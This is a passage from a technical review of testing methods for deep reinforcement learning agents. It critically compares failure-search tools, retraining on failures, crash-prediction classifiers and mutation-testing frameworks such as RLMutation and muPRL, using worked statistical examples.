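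Lin and colleagues conclude that their method reduces the number of tests needed by at least 50% compared with random testing. The measured reductions range from 58% on the humanoid to 87% on the cart and the lander. However, random testing happened to need 1,261 tests on the humanoid, when its failure rate implies about 893. Compared with that expected number, the reduction is 41%. On the other three tasks, the reduction is at least 75% by either comparison, so the method clearly works well there.

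Its advantage comes partly from the tester's knowledge, which the other methods did not use. The experiment did not include a version of random testing that drew more of its tests from the same difficult areas, so we can't tell how much the even spacing adds. The tester's guess need not be exact. With the hill-climbing car, the failures lay to one side of the predicted spot, and the method still found one in about a fifth of the tests that random testing needed.

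The differences between tasks also show when rewards can guide a search. The cart earns one point per step for up to 500 steps, so every passing test scores 500, whether it nearly failed or succeeded easily, and the reward cannot guide a search. On the lander, some safe starts in the middle of the range earned low rewards and probably led the search away from the failures. On the hill-climbing car, low rewards surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests. That count excludes the 2,000 passing tests that Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz at the start. If these were counted, MDPFuzz would have needed more tests than Prior Random Testing on every task.

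MDPFuzz's coverage model can scale badly. On the humanoid task, it took about 553 seconds to analyse one test, so preparing the starting pool would have taken over 12 days. Lin and colleagues switched the model off for that task.

The quality-diversity results also depend on the choice of settings. Lin and colleagues used the original settings for the lander but adapted the taxi settings for the other three tasks. The walker experiments had already shown that a search's success can vary with its behaviour descriptor.

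Prior Random Testing also had the highest diversity score on all four tasks. The score measures how widely a method spread all of its 10,000 tests, including those that passed, so a method built to space its tests evenly should do well even if its failures are not varied. The maps of the tests are more informative. On the cart, quality-diversity search found many failures but none in one failing area near the left edge, and Lin and colleagues judged that more tests would be unlikely to help. Once that search finds a failure, it concentrates on mutating it, so it can find many failures without ever trying some areas.

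## Whether varied failures do more to repair a policy

Mazouni and colleagues argued that varied failures help developers improve a policy. Retraining is the most direct test of this claim. If it is right, a policy retrained on varied failures should fail less often than one retrained on the same amount of data from failures that resemble one another, including in tests that were not used to collect the failures.

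A failure shows what went wrong but not what the policy should have done instead. Researchers have found better actions using people's labels, the reward, and the policy's own successes in similar situations.

### Early uses of failures

In 2022, Pang and colleagues used failures found by MDPFuzz to retrain the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. They labelled 13,600 frames from failing episodes by hand with actions that would have avoided a collision, added an equal number of frames from randomly sampled episodes, and continued the training. In another 12 hours, MDPFuzz found 29 failures, compared with 139 before. The average reward from 3,000 ordinary starts hardly changed. This is good evidence that failures are useful for repair when people can supply the correct actions. But the ACAS Xu networks were trained on labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning, and the experiment did not compare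 varied failures with similar ones.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) uses failures to describe when a policy fails. Its tool, STARLA, runs a genetic search on whole episodes, each stored as a list of states and actions. The search favours episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions that the policy barely preferred to the alternatives.

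STARLA combines two episodes by joining the start of one to the end of the other where their states are equivalent for the policy. Let Q(s, a) be the policy's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. Two states are equivalent if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up and d sets how coarse the comparison is. With d = 1, estimates of 40.2 and 40.7 both round up to 41. STARLA also alters states partway through an episode and lets the policy continue from there. At the end, it runs the joined episodes and keeps the failures that the policy can reproduce. If the policy chooses an unexpected action, STARLA replaces its observation with the recorded state, so some failures may depend on a slightly false reading.

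With the same number of episodes, STARLA found 25% more failures than random testing on a cart that balances a pole, and 11% more on a hill-climbing car. Zolfagharian and colleagues then trained decision trees to separate failures from passes. A tree sorts episodes through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through it is a rule. One rule predicts that the cart will leave its track if it gets close to the right edge with the pole leaning hard to the right, and was never further from the edge with a smaller lean.

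In the cart episodes, the rules caught a median of 98.9% of failures, and a median of 98.75% of the episodes they flagged were failures. Half of the episodes in the data were failures, so these figures imply that the rules also flag about 1.25% of passing episodes. If a policy failed only 1% of the time, more than half of the warnings would be false. The example rule describes a cart that is already almost certain to fail, so it does not show a developer which earlier decision to change. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest using the failures and rules for retraining, but they did not test this.

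### Retraining the walking robot

Kang and colleagues retrained a policy on failures from all six methods they compared. They used only the walking robot, because the hill-climbing car was too simple and the driving task would have taken over a month of training.

The walker's learning algorithm uses stored transitions, each of which records one step's state, action and reward, and what happened next. For each testing method, the team combined 10,000 transitions from its failures with 90,000 from the original training. They made each failure transition ten times as likely to be selected as an original one, so failures supplied about 53% of the training examples. They then made 50,000 small updates to the policy without running the simulator, and tested it for another 12 hours.

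Unlike the ACAS Xu frames, these failures came without correct answers. The penalty for falling can discourage the actions that led to a fall, but the policy has to learn better actions from the rest of the data.

The table shows how the number of failures changed after each repair. A minus sign means the method in that column found fewer failures than before.

| Source of the failures used in the repair | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | Quality-diversity search |
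|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| Quality-diversity search | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

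When the same method supplied the failures for the repair and tested the repaired policy, failures fell most with quality-diversity search, from 2,418 to 1,414 (41.5%). MDPFuzz had the next largest reduction, at 19.5%. Kang and colleagues suggest that quality-diversity search did best because its failures were more varied.

The last column is strong evidence against that explanation. When quality-diversity search tested the repaired policies, four of the other five repairs did better than the one based on its own failures. The 41.5% therefore reflects how easily that search's failure count falls more than the value of its failures for repair. Other testing methods often found more failures after the same repair, with increases of 30.7% under MDPFuzz and 15.1% under random testing.

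Random testing gives the fairest estimate of how often the robot falls across the whole test distribution, because it does not concentrate on any region. By this measure, three repairs reduced falls and three increased them. The CureFuzz column is much less informative, because CureFuzz seems to stop after one failure per starting case and its count stayed between 785 and 804 across all the repairs.

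Only the repair with SeqDivFuzz's failures reduced the number of failures under all six methods. The paper's text reports improvements of 17.5% to 79.5%, but its table shows smaller ones, including 6.7% under MDPFuzz and 2.0% under CureFuzz. The drop under SeqDivFuzz itself, from 85 failures to 75, is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Number against variety

SeqDivFuzz found only 85 failures, while MDPFuzz found 8,952, yet SeqDivFuzz's repair did better under random testing. Finding more failures did not guarantee a better repair, which is not surprising because every method supplied the same number of failure transitions. SeqDivFuzz needed about 118 transitions from each failure, whereas MDPFuzz could have taken one or two from each. The paper does not explain how the team chose the transitions, so some repairs may have used nearly whole episodes and others scattered steps.

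Output diversity does not explain the results either. In the main comparison, quality-diversity search had the highest output-diversity score on the walker, and SeqDivFuzz tied for the lowest. SeqDivFuzz had the most varied starting configurations, so input diversity may be more useful for repair. But the input-diversity score was unreliable, and the other five methods had identical scores despite very different repair results.

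A researcher could isolate the effect of variety by retraining one copy of the policy on failures from many clusters and another on the same number of failures from a single cluster, with both sets drawn from one testing method. A third copy, retrained only on normal transitions, would show how much of any improvement came from the extra training. Kang and colleagues report no such control. They also tested only one policy on one task, and their tables do not show how much the results vary when the same repair is repeated.

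The failure counts before repair also differ, without explanation, from those in the study's main comparison, although both come from 12-hour tests of the walker.

| Method | Main comparison | Before repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 4,399 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 8,952 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 804 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 773 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 85 |
| Quality-diversity search | 7,330 | 2,418 |

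Chance cannot explain this, because random testing's count varied by only about 1% between runs of the main comparison. A slower computer could have reduced some of the counts, but CureFuzz had finished the main comparison with hours to spare. The percentage changes are still meaningful if the tests before and after repair used identical settings. But an unstated difference in set-up apparently cut quality-diversity search's count by two thirds without any repair, more than the 41.5% reduction from the repair.

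### New failures in place of old ones

A repair can also break behaviour that used to work, which software engineers call a regression. To check for this, Kang and colleagues ran each repaired policy on the 1,000 random test cases they had used to measure the original failure rate. The original policy failed 16. The next table assumes that the paper's regression rate is the share of all 1,000 cases that the policy passed before the repair and failed after it.

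| Source of the failures used in the repair | Failures after repair | Old failures fixed | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 26 | 10 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 12 | 13 |
| G-Model | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Quality-diversity search | 19 | 12 | 15 |

Every repair fixed most of the old failures, but each also introduced at least nine new ones. The repair that used failures from random testing introduced twice as many as it fixed. The quality-diversity repair fixed 12 of 16 old failures and introduced 15 new ones, raising the failure rate from 1.6% to 1.9%. The sample is too small to show whether this repair made the policy worse overall, since the difference is well within chance. But the total can stay almost the same while most of the individual failures change, so a developer who reran only the old failures would have missed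 the new ones and might have called the repair a success.

The two measures can give opposite results. After the policy was repaired with the failures that random testing had found, the 12-hour random test found 8.1% fewer failures, but the policy failed 26 of the 1,000 cases, up from 16. The 12-hour test has far less sampling error because it found thousands of failures, but its total also depends on how many tests can run in 12 hours.

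### Predicting a fall

Developers can also use failures to train a monitor that warns of a coming crash. Pang and colleagues built an early version that looks for abnormal activity in the policy's neurons. On each of their five models, it ranked a randomly chosen abnormal example above a randomly chosen normal one at least 78% of the time.

Kang and colleagues trained one fall classifier for each testing method on the walker's observations and actions. They took the normal examples from random points in successful walks. On failures from the other methods, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate in 21 of the 30 pairings, and they mistook at most 5.2% of normal walks for falls. They conclude that failures from different methods have common features.

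Accuracy understates how many failures the classifiers missed, because only 30% of the examples were failures and a classifier that never predicted one would still be 70% accurate. The classifier trained on random testing's failures was 93.2% accurate on CureFuzz's examples, with almost no false alarms, so it must have missed about 22% of CureFuzz's failures. Classifiers trained on failures from random testing, MDPFuzz or quality-diversity search missed between 16% and 22% of those from CureFuzz, G-Model and SeqDivFuzz. Classifiers trained on failures from the latter three methods missed no more than about 8% of those from the first three.

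The methods therefore seem to find falls that mostly look alike, though their causes may differ. CureFuzz, G-Model and SeqDivFuzz may also find a kind of fall that the other methods rarely find. Those three had the lowest output diversity scores on the walker, which is another reason not to treat the number of clusters as a count of distinct faults.

SeqDivFuzz found only about 100 failures per run, too few to supply the 900 failing examples in its dataset without repeats. Repeated examples could make its classifier look more accurate on its own failures.

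### Retraining robot arms

Studies of robot arms come closer to a fair test of variety. Zhao and colleagues retrained their three models on scenes from either the quality-diversity search or the failure-only search. They kept the shortest successful run from each scene so the models had good actions to imitate, and added 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting.

On scenes held back from the failure-only search, the three original models succeeded 28%, 46% and 55% of the time. Retraining on that search's other scenes changed these rates to 25%, 48% and 69%, so the first model got slightly worse at the kind of scene it had trained on. Retraining on the quality-diversity scenes gave 30%, 76% and 58%. The second model's large gain is good evidence that variety helps, because the two searches had found similar numbers of usable scenes for that model. The third model improved more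 with the failure-only scenes, which shows that focused training can still be better for a narrow set of conditions.

Another result suggests that variety can help even without a search. The team also retrained the third model on the usable scenes from its uniform sample of the whole permitted range. On the scenes from the two searches, this model succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than one retrained on small random changes to the standard scene. Zhao and colleagues call the two approaches comparable, which understates the difference on these harder scenes.

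The evidence from written instructions is mixed. Srikanth and colleagues paired existing demonstrations with new wordings of the instructions, so the robots learned to connect unfamiliar instructions with movements that were already correct. They compared wordings from their quality-diversity search with plain rephrasings and with wordings from a search that favours those causing the most failures. The table gives average success rates on the original instructions and on new wordings that the models had not trained on.

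| Model | No retraining | Plain rephrasing | Failure-seeking search | Quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9% | 55.8% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| π₀.₅ | 76.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 49.4% |

Quality-diversity search was clearly best on only one model. In a second simulator, retraining on its wordings raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 37.0% to 52.2%, but retraining on plain rephrasings raised it to 60.5%. Srikanth and colleagues point out that their method ranks first if they exclude one of the five tasks, which they justify by noting that the original model struggled with it. This might indicate where the method works best, but it is weaker evidence than the result on all five tasks.

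Other studies show that training on more kinds of failure can help, but they don't separate the effect of variety from that of more data. In *RoboMD* (2024), a robot policy reached 71.25% accuracy when retrained on one failure and 92.83% when retrained on a selected set of failures, which contained three times as much data. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes a repair that used about 100 new demonstrations in each of three difficult conditions: blue lighting, a blue table background and a different table height. Performance improved two- to sevenfold, and the benefit carried over to other conditions. A developer may therefore not need examples of every kind of failure if the same training reduces several kinds.

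Two methods from November 2026 organise the whole repair around kinds of failure. Ordinary runs produce only a few examples of each kind, so *RoboCoEvo* (2026) makes slightly altered copies of each observed failure. It also keeps the training data from earlier rounds. Near-copies are a nuisance when a tester is counting faults, but here they give the policy more practice on the same problem. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), an AI coding agent uses a few failures of one kind to write a program for the task, then tries the program on other failures in the group. Such trials could also help testers check their clusters, because a cluster may contain more than one fault if a correction works for only some of its members.

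## RLMutation: mutating environments, agents and networks

The practice of planting faults to judge a set of tests comes from ordinary software, where a tester makes one small change to a working program and reruns the tests.

Suppose a program fails any student whose score is less than 50. *MIST-RL* (2026), a method that mutates ordinary Python code, includes an operator that changes "less than" to "less than or equal to". Tests with scores of 30 and 80 give the same results on both versions, so the mutant survives, which shows that no test covers the boundary. A test with a score of exactly 50 kills the mutant.

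The planted faults are useful only as stand-ins for real ones. The method assumes that programmers write nearly correct code, so their mistakes resemble small changes. It also assumes that tests sensitive enough to catch small faults will catch complicated ones, which is known as the coupling effect. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reports strong support for the coupling effect in ordinary software, including a study at Google in which tests written to kill mutants also detected real bugs.

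The support is weaker for neural networks. For 86 real faults in networks trained on labelled examples, Ahmed and colleagues measured the probability that an input that kills a mutant also exposes the real fault. The median probability was above 0.5 for most operators that change the data or program before training, and about 0.6 for the best. Operators that alter a finished network generally did worse. The study did not include reinforcement learning.

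### The first operators for reinforcement learning

Yuteng Lu, Weidi Sun and Meng Sun published the first mutation-testing method for reinforcement learning in 2021 and a fuller version in 2022. An image classifier comes with a fixed set of test images, but an agent that learns by interacting with its surroundings has no equivalent (Lu, 2023, *Testing-based Machine Learning Systems Safety Strengthening*). The three researchers therefore used whole environments as tests.

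Some of RLMutation's operators corrupt what the agent receives, by raising low rewards, lowering high ones, or delaying, hiding or repeating states. Others damage the agent itself. One of these randomly alters the Q-table, which stores the estimated future reward of each action in each state. Others remove neurons from the network's first or last layer, or change the exploration rate, which is the probability that the agent tries a random action during training. An agent whose rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, rarely takes several non-random actions in a row.

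In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues raised three objections to these operators. Some work with only a few learning algorithms. Removing neurons often makes the program crash, which any test would detect. And some, such as shuffling the order in which an agent revisits old experiences, don't match any fault developers are known to have made. They based most of the operators in their own tool, RLMutation, on published lists of real faults.

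*DRLMutation* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes 107 mutation operators, almost ten times as many as RLMutation has, and tries them on five tasks, including driving in CARLA. But RLMutation's experiments are still useful because they show how much a mutation score depends on the definition of "killed".

### Eleven operators at three levels

| Level | Operator | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|
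| Environment | Reward noise | adds random noise to the reward |
| Environment | Mangled | returns a random next state and an unrelated random reward |
| Environment | Random | returns the next state and reward from some other step |
| Environment | Repeat | returns the previous observation again |
| Agent | No discount factor | counts distant rewards as much as immediate ones |
| Agent | No reverse | adds up an episode's rewards in the wrong order |
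| Agent | Missing state update | keeps recording the same current state |
| Agent | Missing terminal state | does not record that the episode has ended |
| Agent | Incorrect loss function | trains the network with a wrong measure of error |
| Policy | Activation change | replaces the function that each neuron applies to its input |
| Policy | Optimiser change | replaces the method that adjusts the network's weights |

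All of these mutations act during training, so every mutant needs a newly trained agent. CartPole, the pole-balancing task, shows how a fault at each level works.

At the environment level, the Repeat operator makes the environment report the previous observation again. Suppose the pole leans 3 degrees to the right, the agent pushes the cart to the right, and the lean falls to 2 degrees. The environment still reports 3 degrees, so the push seems to have had no effect. If this happens at every step, the agent's observations are always one step old. A pole moves little in one step, which may be why agents trained with one of the algorithms still balanced it.

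At the agent level, a missing terminal state changes the value that the agent learns to expect. The agent earns 1 point per step, and the value of a step is normally

1 + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

When the pole falls, the episode is over and the value should be 1. With γ at 0.99 and a network estimate of 50 for the next state, an agent that does not record the ending computes 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 instead, so dropping the pole looks about as good as balancing it.

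At the policy level, suppose a neuron receives −1 when the pole leans slightly to the left and −2 when it leans further. With the tanh function, the neuron outputs −0.76 and −0.96. With ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0, it outputs 0 both times, so its output doesn't distinguish the two leans. Other neurons may still distinguish them, and training can adapt the weights to the new function, so this mutant may be as good as the original.

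### Why one pair of agents is not enough

Two training runs with different random numbers produce different agents even without a planted fault, so Tambon and colleagues trained 20 original agents and 20 copies of each mutant. They used CartPole and the lunar lander with three learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN), and trained nearly 1,500 agents in total.

Lu and colleagues had compared one mutant with one original agent, and counted the mutant as killed if

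(mutant's average reward) / (original's average reward) < θ

with θ = 0.8. Tambon and colleagues raised θ to 0.9 and applied the rule to 20 pairs. For a lander trained by A2C without a discount factor, nine of the 20 pairs met the condition. Two testers who each trained a single pair would therefore disagree about this mutant roughly half the time.

A mutant can also go undetected because the original agent performs poorly. With DQN on the lander, 19 of the 20 pairs revealed each of six mutants, some of them very badly damaged. In the remaining pair, the original agent was probably so poor that the mutants could hardly do worse. The original DQN landers averaged 155 points, with a standard deviation of 84, and those trained by A2C averaged 141. Both averages are below the 200 points that count as solving the task.

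The ratio has another weakness on the lander, where rewards can be negative. If an original agent scores −100 and its mutant −200, the ratio is 2 and the mutant survives, although it did much worse.

### Three definitions of a killed mutant

Tambon and colleagues compared three definitions that use all 20 agents on each side.

Under the ratio definition, a mutant is killed if at least 80% of the pairs have a ratio below 0.9.

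The reward test, adapted from work on image classifiers, compares the two groups of average rewards. It kills the mutant if the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and large enough compared with the variation between agents:

d = |mean of originals − mean of mutants| / (pooled standard deviation) ≥ 0.5

It also requires enough statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a difference of the observed size. With 20 agents on each side, this requires a d of at least about 0.9. The results include inconclusive cases among the survivors.

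The distance test first measures how much the original agents differ from one another. It repeatedly draws samples of 10 agents and calculates the Hellinger distance between their rewards. If P and Q give the share of agents in each range of rewards, the standard formula is

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √[sum over all ranges of (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)²]

The paper prints the formula without the square roots of P and Q. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If all the original agents score 500, while 80% of the mutants score 500 and the rest score 300, H is 0.32. The same statistical test as before then checks whether the distances between originals and mutants differ from those among the originals.

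The next table counts the settings (combinations of task and algorithm) in which each definition killed each mutant. These tests used the agents' training environment.

| Mutant | Settings | Ratio | Reward test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward noise | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| No discount factor | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Missing terminal state | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Activation changed to ReLU | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
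| Activation changed to sigmoid | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Six other mutants | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 68 | 44 | 49 | 57 |

Half of the cases involve faults so severe that the definition of a kill makes no difference. In the other half, the number of kills rises from 10 with the ratio to 23 with the distance test. For A2C agents on CartPole, the mutation score is 58%, 83% or 100% depending on the definition, even though the agents and the test are the same.

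The planted faults can contain mistakes of their own. The team later corrected a coding error in the DQN mutant with no discount factor, and the ratio then no longer killed that mutant on CartPole. This lowers the ratio's total to 43.

### More kills do not make a better definition

Tambon and colleagues treat the higher totals as an improvement. They write that the reward test killed more mutants than the ratio in every setting except DQN on the lander, but their table shows more kills in only three of the six settings and equal numbers in two. A definition can also produce a high total by counting mutants as killed when they are no worse than the originals.

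This could happen on CartPole, where all the original PPO and A2C agents scored 500, the maximum. Suppose that seven of 20 mutated agents scored 499 and the rest 500. The average drop would be about a third of a point, but d would be 1.0 because the scores hardly vary, so the reward test would kill the mutant. The ratio would be at least 0.998 for every pair, so the mutant would survive the ratio test.

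A single agent can change the result of the distance test. If 19 mutated agents score 500 and one scores 300, the reward test gives d = 0.32 and the mutant survives. But a random sample of 10 mutated agents includes the weak one half the time, and the distance is then 0.23 instead of 0. The distances among the original agents are always 0, so d rises to 1.4, and enough repeated samples will make the result statistically significant. But the samples all come from the same 20 agents, so drawing more adds no new information about the fault.

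This may have affected the actual results. On CartPole, only the distance test killed the PPO and A2C mutants with a missing terminal state and the PPO mutant with a ReLU activation. In all three cases, exactly one of the 20 mutated agents scored below 450. The planted fault might occasionally ruin training, or that one low score might be bad luck. If training without a planted fault went wrong 5% of the time, 20 original agents would still all succeed 36% of the time. To find out, a researcher could apply the test to two groups of original agents and count how often it reports a kill. The paper describes no such check, so its results do not show whether the distance test is more accurate or just more easily triggered.

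All three definitions also reduce an agent's behaviour to its average reward. If the original agent tips over to the right and a mutant tips over to the left equally often, for the same reward, the mutant would survive even though it fails differently. A high mutation score therefore does not show that the tests can distinguish kinds of failure.

### Finding environments that separate the mutants

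RLMutation creates more tests by changing the physics of the task, whereas the test cases in earlier sections change only the starting state. It varies the masses of the cart and pole in CartPole, and the gravity and side-engine power for the lander.

Very small changes to the environment would give the same results as the original, and very large ones would make every agent fail. The tool therefore looks for the tipping point where the original agents' rewards begin to differ from their usual level. If the agents do badly with a cart of mass 20 but normally with the usual mass of 1, the search tries 10.5. If they still do normally, it tries 15.25, and it keeps halving the gap until it is close to the tipping point. It then looks for more environments between the tipping points. The search saves computation by running only the original agents, not the mutants, on each candidate environment.

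This produced four test environments for CartPole and up to nine for the lander. Mutants were generally harder to kill on the lander, and Tambon and colleagues suggest that faults become harder to detect as tasks become more complex. The lander's original agents also varied more between training runs, which makes any given drop in reward harder to detect.

Some faults were detected only in certain environments. For PPO landers with a ReLU activation, the reward test killed the mutant in four of eight environments, all with weaker gravity than the original. When gravity was close to its original value, the test killed the mutant only if the side engines were also more powerful. Recording which environments kill a mutant therefore gives more information about a fault than counting the kills, and could help a tester tell planted faults apart.

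### Two faults in one agent

A higher-order mutant contains several planted faults. In ordinary code, one line that adds 1 too many and another that subtracts 1 too many can cancel out on most inputs, so tests that catch either fault alone may miss the pair. Such mutants are useful because they are harder to kill.

RLMutation combines only faults that some of its environments kill and others do not. This excluded the mutants that no environment killed and six that every environment killed. It then trained 20 agents with each possible pair of the remaining faults. On CartPole, the distance test killed nearly every mutant in every environment, which left no pairs to combine.

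Let T_H be the set of environments that kill the combined mutant, and T_A and T_B the sets that kill its two faults separately. The combined mutant is "subsuming" if

|T_H| < |T_A ∪ T_B|

which means that fewer environments kill it than kill at least one of its parts. It is "strongly subsuming" if every environment that kills it also kills both parts:

T_H ⊂ T_A ∩ T_B

| Definition of killed | Combined mutants | Subsuming | Strongly subsuming |
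|---|---|---|---|
| Reward test | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Distance test | 23 | 16 | 0 |

Tambon and colleagues conclude that most of the combined mutants are harder to kill than their parts. The definition of subsuming does not guarantee this. Suppose environments 1 and 2 kill fault A, environments 3 and 4 kill fault B, and environments 1, 2 and 3 kill the combination. The combination is subsuming because three environments kill it, fewer than the four that kill at least one of the two faults. Yet it is easier to kill than either fault alone, since only two environments kill each fault.

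The two strongly subsuming mutants are better examples. Both came from PPO agents on CartPole, where three of the four environments killed each fault on its own. By definition, at most two can have killed the combination, so one fault seems to have partly hidden the other. With only four environments, though, a single borderline verdict could change a mutant's classification.

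## muPRL: mutants made from real programming faults

Some of RLMutation's planted faults are mistakes in writing a learning algorithm, such as adding up rewards in the wrong order. Many developers instead take an algorithm from a library and choose its settings, which they can get wrong even if the library's code is correct. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) collected such mistakes and built a mutation tool, muPRL, that plants them.

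### From bug reports to mutation operators

The team searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for projects that use Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and found 4,272. After excluding tutorials and projects with few users or contributors, they kept 43 and collected 1,120 bug reports and code changes from them. They added 1,667 code-containing posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, for a total of 2,787 items.

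Two people read each item and labelled the fault it described, or discarded the item if it described no relevant fault. Their agreement was 0.546 before they discussed their differences and 0.926 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A common rule rejects data with agreement below 0.667. The higher score shows that the readers could settle their disagreements, but not that two new readers would choose the same labels.

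The resulting taxonomy has 48 types of fault in eight categories. Some developers gave rewards so rarely that the agent could not learn from them. Others began every training episode in the same state, left out information the agent needed to choose well, or stopped training too soon. Thomas and colleagues derived 15 mutation operators from these types and implemented eight. Each of the eight changes one training setting.

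| Setting changed | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | how much later rewards count |
| Training length | how long the agent trains |
| Learning start | how many random steps the agent takes before it begins to learn |
| Rollout steps | how much experience the agent collects before each update |
| Entropy coefficient | how strongly training favours a policy that keeps some randomness |
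| Minimum exploration rate | how often the agent still tries random actions late in training |
| Network update frequency | how often the agent refreshes the copy of its network that it uses to estimate future rewards |
| Polyak constant | how far that copy moves towards the current network at each refresh |

The team did not implement operators that need new code for each task, such as one that makes rewards rarer. The tool therefore leaves out most of the mistakes developers make when designing rewards.

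Unlike a missing line of code, a wrong setting can be slightly or badly wrong. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.00003 with a factor of 0.9, at which the agent effectively ignores it. Thomas and colleagues drew five values at random for each operator, from ranges based on the ones developers search when they tune an agent. The mutants therefore resemble real faults in kind, but the sizes of the errors do not come from the bug reports.

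All eight operators act before training, as did those that produced the more realistic mutants in Ahmed and colleagues' study of ordinary neural networks. Thomas and colleagues did not check whether tests that kill their mutants also expose real faults.

### Ten pairs and Fisher's exact test

The experiments used CartPole, the lunar lander, the parking task and the simulated humanoid, each with two learning algorithms. For each of the eight settings, the team trained ten original agents and ten copies of every mutant, about 1,700 mutated agents in total. Each mutated agent shared a random seed with one of the originals, so the two trained on the same sequence of starting configurations.

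For each pair, the team counted failures and applied Fisher's exact test, which calculates how surprising the difference would be if both agents were equally likely to fail. Suppose each agent runs L tests and they fail K times between them. The probability that exactly x of those failures belong to the original is

P(x) = C(L, x) × C(L, K − x) / C(2L, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The p-value is the total probability of all splits that are at least as unlikely as the observed one. If the original fails 2 of 50 tests and the mutant fails 10, the probabilities for x = 2, 1 and 0 are 0.0120, 0.0018 and 0.0001. They add up to 0.0139, and the equally lopsided splits in the other direction double this to 0.028. The tests kill the mutated agent if the p-value is below 0.05 and it failed more often than its original.

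| Original's failures | Mutant's failures | p-value | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 0.27 | no |
| 2 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 0.09 | no |
| 2 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.028 | yes |
| 4 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 0.008 | yes |

A mutant that fails three times as often as the original can survive 50 tests. The rows with 8 and 16 mutant failures have the same failure rates, 4% for the original and 16% for the mutant, so doubling the number of tests is enough to kill the mutant that survived with 8 failures.

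The team then combined the ten pairs into a killing rate:

killing rate = (number of pairs killed) / (n − w)

where n is the number of pairs and w is the number in which the original failed more often than the mutant. A mutant counts as killed if the rate is at least 0.5.

Leaving out the w pairs can make a harmless change look like a fault. Suppose a change has no effect on average, but chance in training makes the mutant worse in five pairs and better in the other five. The difference is significant in three pairs of each group. The rule drops the five pairs in which the original did worse, so the killing rate is 3/5 = 0.6 and the mutant counts as killed. Over all ten pairs, the rate would be 0.3. As with RLMutation's distance test, a comparison between unaltered agents would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't report one.

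Thomas and colleagues repeated the pairwise verdicts with another statistical method, the bootstrap, and got the same answer for 88% of the mutated agents. In 65% of the disagreements, the agent counted as killed only under Fisher's test. They take this as a sign that Fisher's test is better at detecting differences, but the extra kills could also be false positives.

### Discarding uninformative mutants

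A change may be too small to affect the agent, in which case no test can kill the mutant, or so damaging that any test will kill it. To identify both kinds, the team reran each pair of agents from the starting configurations used in training. They labelled a mutant "likely equivalent" to the original if even these configurations did not kill it, and trivial if, on average, it failed more than 90% of the training configurations that the original passed. They discarded both kinds and, for each operator, kept the remaining value closest to the original setting.

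The mutation score is the average killing rate over the m operators that still have a mutant:

mutation score = (killing rate 1 + … + killing rate m) / m

A useful set of mutants should give good tests a higher score than poor ones. Thomas and colleagues measure this with

sensitivity = (strong score − weak score) / strong score

where the two scores come from a strong and a weak set of tests. If the weak tests score higher, they set the sensitivity to 0.

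### Easy tests against hard ones

To make the weak set, the team ran 200 random tests on an original agent and kept the 50 in which it stayed furthest from failure. In CartPole, an episode fails if the cart moves 2.4 metres from the centre or the pole tips by more than 12 degrees. When the cart is 0.6 metres out and the pole leans 9 degrees, the agent has 75% of its distance margin left and 25% of its angle margin, and the smaller figure is used as its distance from failure at that moment. A test's score is the lowest value in the episode.

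To make the strong test set, muPRL trains a failure predictor for each mutant, much as INDAGO does. It then chooses 100 tests, each with the highest predicted chance of failure among 500 random candidates. The table gives the average results for muPRL's mutants, with RLMutation's sensitivity where the study measured it. SAC and TQC are two more learning algorithms.

| Task and algorithm | Weak score | Strong score | Sensitivity | RLMutation's sensitivity |
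|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| CartPole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Lander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
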